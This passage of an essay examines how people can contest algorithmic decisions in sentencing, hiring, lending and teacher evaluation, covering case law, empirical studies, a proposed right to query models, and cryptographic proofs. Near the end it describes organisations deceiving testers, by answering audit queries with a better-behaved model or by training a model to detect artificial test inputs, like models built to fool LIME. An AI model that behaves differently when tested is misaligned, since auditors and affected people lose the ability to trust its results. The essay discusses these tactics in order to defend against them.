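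Loomis argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and that he could not check the scores because the company behind COMPAS kept its method secret. His expert testified that the court did not know whether the comparison group came from Wisconsin. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court unanimously upheld the sentence (Wisconsin State Public Defender, *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing*, 2016). The trial judge had given other reasons for the sentence and said he would have imposed the same one without the scores. But the Supreme Court required officials to attach warnings that the method is secret and that nobody had validated it in Wisconsin (Today's General Counsel, *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing*).

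The results differ mainly because the scores carried different weight. The Houston court described the COMPAS score as a "non-determinative factor", whereas Houston's school district had told some teachers in writing that it was dismissing them over their value-added scores. The teachers could also rely on a specific rule about detail, and they only needed to show that their claim deserved a trial, while Loomis wanted a court to undo his sentence.

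It is hard to establish how much a score counted in a decision. A judge who has read that a defendant is high risk cannot easily tell what he would have decided without the score, and the defendant has no way to check. Distinguishing decisions by how much the score counted also lets an institution keep a score secret by listing other reasons beside it. Colorado's new rules avoid some of this difficulty by presuming that a score influenced anyone who looked at it.

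### What 168 legal cases can establish

Stewart tried to measure how much access to evidence matters, using 168 cases from 2012 to 2025 in which an algorithm played a material part in a decision that someone formally challenged. The cases come from legal databases, the enforcement records of five US agencies, and lists compiled by academics, journalists and campaigners.

Stewart recorded full access if the challengers obtained the inputs, the outputs and either the software's logic or comparable cases. Partial access meant they had outputs, or enough aggregate data to infer a pattern. A success was a judgment, court order or regulatory finding against the organisation, or a settlement of at least $50,000.

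| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Still open | Success rate in resolved cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

Challengers with some access won 101 of 109 resolved cases, and those without any won 1 of 11. The one win without access came in California, where public and political pressure led the state to reverse mass lockouts from unemployment benefits. All six failures with full access concerned online platforms, which US law largely shields from liability for what their users post.

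The quality of the organisation's explanation made no visible difference. Among challengers with access, the success rate was 94% whether they received a detailed explanation or none. The four challengers without access who received a detailed explanation all lost.

These figures cannot show that access causes success, as Stewart acknowledges. The disputes that reach litigation are a select group, judges may order disclosure more readily when a claim looks strong, and companies may settle when disclosure would embarrass them. Stewart also coded every case alone and, after recoding 50 of them two weeks later, got nearly the same results, but another person might have coded them differently.

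In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims about the software, and no access if their claims stayed general. Specific claims are more likely to win regardless of access, so this coding rule creates part of the link between access and winning.

The group without access is very small, and Stewart's counts of it are inconsistent. The main table lists 18 failures, 10 of them without access. The table on explanations lists 19 failures, 12 without access, and the full list of cases has 20 failures, 13 without access. The article also describes three failed cases as having had access, while the full list records them as having none. The contrast with cases that had access still holds, because the success rate without access is between 7% and 9% on any of these counts.

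A bigger problem is that lack of evidence does not explain all of these failures. In three of the 13 failures in the full list, arbitration clauses stopped ride-hailing drivers from suing, and in two, the Federal Trade Commission took no action on a complaint. More evidence would probably not have changed those results. Some of the successes also did not come from an affected person's challenge. For example, Amazon dropped a hiring tool after an internal audit.

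The list includes Loomis but not the Houston teachers' case, which would have been hard to classify because the teachers' expert saw some of the code, and the secrecy of the rest was the basis of their claim rather than an obstacle to it.

### How institutions respond to a challenge

Pi and colleagues chose their 43 disputes from 87 candidates in an incident database, two earlier studies and the news. They stopped when further cases revealed no new patterns. One researcher coded all the cases and two others each checked half, which is sounder than relying on a single coder. They disagreed about 12 cases, mostly because the checkers had found further documents, and settled these by discussion.

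Secrecy, as in Houston, was one of six common ways institutions responded to challenges. The others were denying responsibility, denying or playing down the harm, limiting who could complain and where, defending the software, and making small or late concessions. Pi and colleagues advise challengers to argue about fair procedure, because an institution can rely on its own claims about accuracy when the argument is purely technical.

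*K.W. v. Armstrong* followed that course. Idaho used a formula to set budgets for people on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, and called the formula a trade secret. People whose budgets the state had cut argued that they had no meaningful chance to contest the cuts, and in 2017 they won a court-mandated replacement for the formula. Stewart counts the case as a success with full access, but Pi and colleagues report that Idaho had not fully carried out the settlement by 2026.

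Some disputes were also settled quickly for reasons other than access to evidence. In 2020 the UK government abandoned an algorithm for grading school-leavers within days of a public outcry. Pi and colleagues attribute such quick results to an obvious harm, a clearly responsible institution and an easy alternative, which here was the teachers' assessments. A single refused borrower has none of these advantages, so she depends more on evidence about her own case.

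### A right to query the model

The proposed right, which Stewart calls counterfactual interrogation, would apply when an algorithm played a material part in a decision against someone. That person could ask for access within 30 days, change the inputs up to 50 times, and see the score, margin of error and percentile ranking that each change produced. They would not see the code, the training data or anyone else's information. They would choose which changes to test, whereas in a counterfactual explanation the organisation chooses which change to describe.

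The organisation would have to run the affected person's tests on the version of the model that made the decision. If it had not kept that version, a reviewer would presume in the person's favour, much as a court may when a party loses evidence it should have preserved.

Stewart gives the example of Maria, a 58-year-old engineer. Hiring software scores her at 0.42, below the pass mark of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. When she replaces her name with "Michael Gordon", it rises to 0.58. Any one of four results would give her grounds for appeal:

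- A change turns a rejection into an acceptance, or the reverse.
- A change moves her ranking by more than 15 percentile points.
- A change moves her ranking by more than 5 points, if she was within 10 points of the pass mark.
- At least three changes have effects that fit a known pattern of discrimination.

Maria's new graduation year meets the first condition. This would not get her the job, but the employer would have to explain why the difference is legitimate. Replying that it had trained the software on past data and did not know the reason would not be enough. The employer would owe her an explanation even if a manager made the final decision and claimed to have reached it independently. Under such a rule, the Wisconsin judge could not have settled the challenge just by stating that he would have imposed the same sentence anyway.

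The applicant with the misplaced zero needs only one query. Suppose the test page shows her record, with a debt of 18,000 and a score of 520. She corrects the debt to 1,800, and the score rises to 682, above the 600 she needs. A copy of her file would have revealed the mistake, but the test also shows that the mistake changed the result.

Her case fits Stewart's conditions awkwardly because Stewart designed them for changes that should make no difference, such as a new name or a different date format. Debt should make a difference, so the lender could fairly reply that its formula worked as intended. She is complaining that the lender used the wrong figure, and she still needs a bank statement to prove the right one.

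A test could help her even if the lender never showed her the 18,000. If she entered accurate answers to every question and the software approved her, she would know that the lender had used something else.

### Three kinds of evidence for a reversal

Freiesleben and colleagues ask what evidence should, by a lender's own standards, persuade it to reverse a refusal. They assume the lender wants to lend to people who will repay. Since it cannot know in advance who will, it approves everyone whose estimated chance of repaying is above a threshold.

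An applicant can contest a refusal by proving that a recorded fact is false and that the model would have approved her if the record had been correct. The lender can then defend its refusal only by arguing that its model is unreliable. Because the applicant has to show what the model would have done, Freiesleben and colleagues also want people to have limited access to test it with inputs they choose.

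An applicant can present an **overruling fact**, which is something relevant that the model never considered. A student flagged for cheating by software might show her handwritten notes and earlier drafts. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts chronic fatigue for a patient, Yaojun, because he is vegan and vegan diets are often low in iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder, and his problem is too much iron.

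Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if a lender makes the best possible use of its information, taking more facts into account cannot increase its expected number of mistakes. In practice, when an applicant offers a new fact, the lender has no model that includes it, so the applicant has to persuade a person, who judges how much it matters. Test access does not help, because the test page has no field for the new fact.

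**Disagreement among equally good models.** Training a model involves some arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the process. The same data and method can therefore produce many models that predict equally well overall but disagree about particular people. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. Freiesleben and colleagues measure it for one person as

disagreement = min(share of models that approve her, share that refuse her)

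Suppose the lender trains ten equally good models, and three would approve her while seven would refuse. The disagreement is min(0.3, 0.7) = 0.3. If she should get the loan, seven models are wrong about her, and if she should not, three are. Assuming her data are correct, a lender that picks one of the ten at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of picking a model that is wrong about her.

This figure measures disagreement between the models, not the probability that her refusal was wrong. It can also be low when her case is strong. If nine of ten models would approve her and the lender happened to use the one that refuses her, the disagreement is only 0.1. She would learn more from how many models approve her and how many refuse her than from this figure.

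Small sets of models also tend to understate disagreement. If equally good models as a whole split evenly over an applicant, the true value is 0.5, but sets of ten would give about 0.38 on average. A lender could also choose ten near-identical models to make its decision look secure, so Freiesleben and colleagues want the set drawn at random, without regard to the applicant's data. The measure does not apply to the invented lender, because a person wrote its formula instead of training a model.

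They argue that European law may already entitle people to much of this evidence. The GDPR right to express one's point of view could include the right to present overruling facts, and a right to an explanation could include access to the model to test it. The CJEU did not go that far in Dun & Bradstreet.

### Evidence that starts a review and evidence that ends it

Huang and Grote distinguish the standard for triggering a review from the standard for overturning a decision. They define contestability by the first, while Freiesleben and colleagues look for grounds to overturn the decision. The table applies both standards to the evidence discussed here.

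| Evidence | Enough for a review? | Enough for a reversal? |
|---|---|---|
| A nearby case where the model behaves oddly | Sometimes | No |
| Equally good models split 7 to 3 against her | Yes | Not alone |
| A new name or graduation year changes the result | Yes | If the organisation cannot justify it |
| A relevant fact the model never considered | Yes | If the reviewer finds that it outweighs the rest |
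| A proven input error that changed the result | Yes | Yes |

The split among equally good models is the most debatable entry. Freiesleben and colleagues list it among the kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal, but if most of the models would refuse her, reversing the decision would mean following the minority. It seems better to treat the split as a sign that the software cannot settle her case and that a person should look at it. The argument for reversal is much stronger when most of the models would approve her.

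Most test results would be enough to start a review but not to settle it. A right to test the model is therefore of little use unless the reviewer has the authority to ask for more evidence and to change the decision.

### Copying, gaming and cost

Companies will object that people could use the tests to copy their models. Stewart replies that 50 queries would explore less than 1% of the possibilities in a model with 10 to 50 inputs. That answer is reasonable for a complicated model but not for a simple one. The applicant with the misplaced zero knows that a debt of 18,000 gives 520 points and a debt of 1,800 gives 682. If she guesses that the formula is a straight line, her single query is enough to work out the whole formula, in which someone without debt scores 700 and each thousand of debt lowers the score by 10 points.

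The same method works for any score that adds up weighted inputs. Someone who sees exact scores can work out the formula from one more score than it has inputs, so 50 scores would expose a formula with 49 inputs. The lender could protect its formula by returning only "approved" or "refused", which is all this applicant needs. Maria would lose more, because she could no longer see the smaller effect of her name.

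Stewart cites fair housing tests in response to concerns about gaming. Since 1968, testers in the United States have approached landlords with pairs of applications that differ only in a characteristic such as race, and the gaming that critics predicted did not follow. The comparison is limited because a landlord usually has no formula to extract. With 50 queries each, a hundred refused applicants could pool 5,000. Stewart proposes that organisations watch for such coordination and limit each person to ten queries a month across all applications. One person would then need five months to use all 50 queries, a long time for someone who needs a job or a home.

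For fraud detection, Stewart would give direct access only to a licensed representative, who would run the tests and tell the affected person just what she needed for her appeal. This seems a sensible compromise for a system like CNAF's, although the representatives would need funding and independence from the agency.

Stewart expects costs to be modest because few people would use the right. Americans file about 8 million credit report disputes a year, or one for every 25 consumers who use credit, and each costs $5 to $10 to handle. Stewart uses such comparisons to estimate that testing would add less than 10% to the cost of deploying a system, but no trial supports this figure.

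The queries take little work to run, but the reviews they trigger may take much more. Stewart estimates that even with a threshold of 20 percentile points, stricter than the proposed 15, about 8% of changes would trigger a review. If each test were independent, someone who ran ten would have a 57% chance of triggering at least one review, and someone who ran all 50 would have a 98% chance. Nearly everyone who ran all 50 would therefore have grounds for appeal, whether or not the software had treated them unfairly. Reviewers would need to see all of a person's tests, including those that changed nothing.

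The 5-point threshold for people near the pass mark has a similar weakness. Stewart estimates from informal testing that rewording an input without changing its meaning can move a ranking by 2 to 5 points, so a shift slightly above 5 may be little more than noise.

Freiesleben and colleagues accept that their proposals would be expensive, since they include training extra models and responding to new evidence. But they argue that if an organisation cannot support people who contest its decisions, it may be wrong to automate those decisions. This argument is persuasive for mortgages and welfare benefits, but less so for decisions that a person can easily remedy by going elsewhere.

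### People without the time or skill to test

People have to suspect a cause before they can test it. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, whom employers rejected for low-skilled jobs after he took personality tests. He knew that he had bipolar disorder but may not have realised that it could have affected his answers. Huang and Grote compare him to a patient who knows her own habits but cannot tell which is causing her headaches.

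Discrimination can also depend on a combination of characteristics. Software might reject a woman who is not white, even if she changed only her race or only her sex, but accept her if she changed both. Her 50 queries are enough to test every combination of five characteristics with two possible values each, which give 31 alternatives to her actual profile, but not six, which give 63.

Stewart mainly proposes a standard set of 10 to 15 tests that would run automatically when someone requests them. The organisation would have to report the results in plain language, and regulators would decide which changes the tests include. Publicly funded testers and trained library staff could help with harder cases. Huang and Grote propose case workers who know the law, the field and earlier disputes about the same model.

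These measures would help, but Stewart concedes that most people may still need a professional. Civil rights groups run fair housing tests with trained testers rather than ordinary people looking for a flat. The right might therefore be most useful to unions, legal aid lawyers and charities, which could also notice when many clients' tests reveal the same fault. The applicant could deal with a simple error like the misplaced zero alone if the test page showed her the recorded figures.

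### Proving that the test uses the model that decided

A company could cheat by answering test queries with a different, better-behaved model. Car makers cheated in a similar way by programming engines to run cleanly only during emissions tests. Stewart proposes surprise audits with unusual queries, compulsory logs and penalties. These might deter a company, but the person running a test would still have to trust the answer she received.

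A commitment and zero-knowledge proofs could remove most of that need for trust. For the applicant with the misplaced zero, the procedure would work as follows:

1. In January, as with the sealed log, the lender publicly commits to its formula and pass mark.
2. In March it refuses her. It sends her the data it used and her score, with a proof that the committed formula gives 520 for those data.
3. She submits the same data with a debt of 1,800.
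4. The lender returns a score of 682, with a proof that the committed formula gives this score for the new data.
5. Her phone checks both proofs against the January commitment.

If the lender used another formula for the test and got a different score, it could not produce a valid proof in step 4. Without the proof in step 2, the lender could refuse her with one formula, then commit to a fairer one and use that one for the test. The public commitment prevents the lender from preparing a separate formula for each applicant.

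The commitment must cover every step between the applicant's data and the decision. If the lender later subtracts points under a separate rule, the proofs will be valid but the test will not reproduce the real decision. The lender must also keep the formula and the secret random string behind the commitment for as long as people can ask for tests. The law would have to treat a missing proof as a failure to answer. Otherwise, a lender could avoid an awkward test by claiming a technical fault.

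A lender could still train a single model to recognise unusual combinations of data and treat them more favourably, like the models that fool LIME. This would be of little use when an applicant simply corrects an error, because the applicant's true data look like any other application and the proof establishes what the committed model would give a real person with those data. Maria's tests are more vulnerable to it, because a recent graduation year beside 25 years of experience is easy to recognise as artificial.

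Much of the necessary technology exists. ExpProof already proves hundreds of runs of one committed model for each explanation, and answering 50 queries would require proving far fewer. The main change would be to let the applicant choose the altered copies of her data instead of drawing them at random, as ExpProof does. Stewart's proposal does not include cryptographic proofs, and it is unclear whether anyone has combined the two in a service for applicants who have been refused.

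Proofs would not stop people from copying a model, because the scores reveal the same information with or without them.

Such proofs could, however, have addressed part of the Houston teachers' complaint. The judge called a score accurate if SAS had calculated it by its own method, from the right data, with properly tested software. A proof could have shown that SAS followed its method without exposing the code. It would not have revealed a mistake in the code, because the program would have repeated the mistake. The teachers would also have needed to check their own students' test results, and someone with access to the rest of the state's results would have had to check those.
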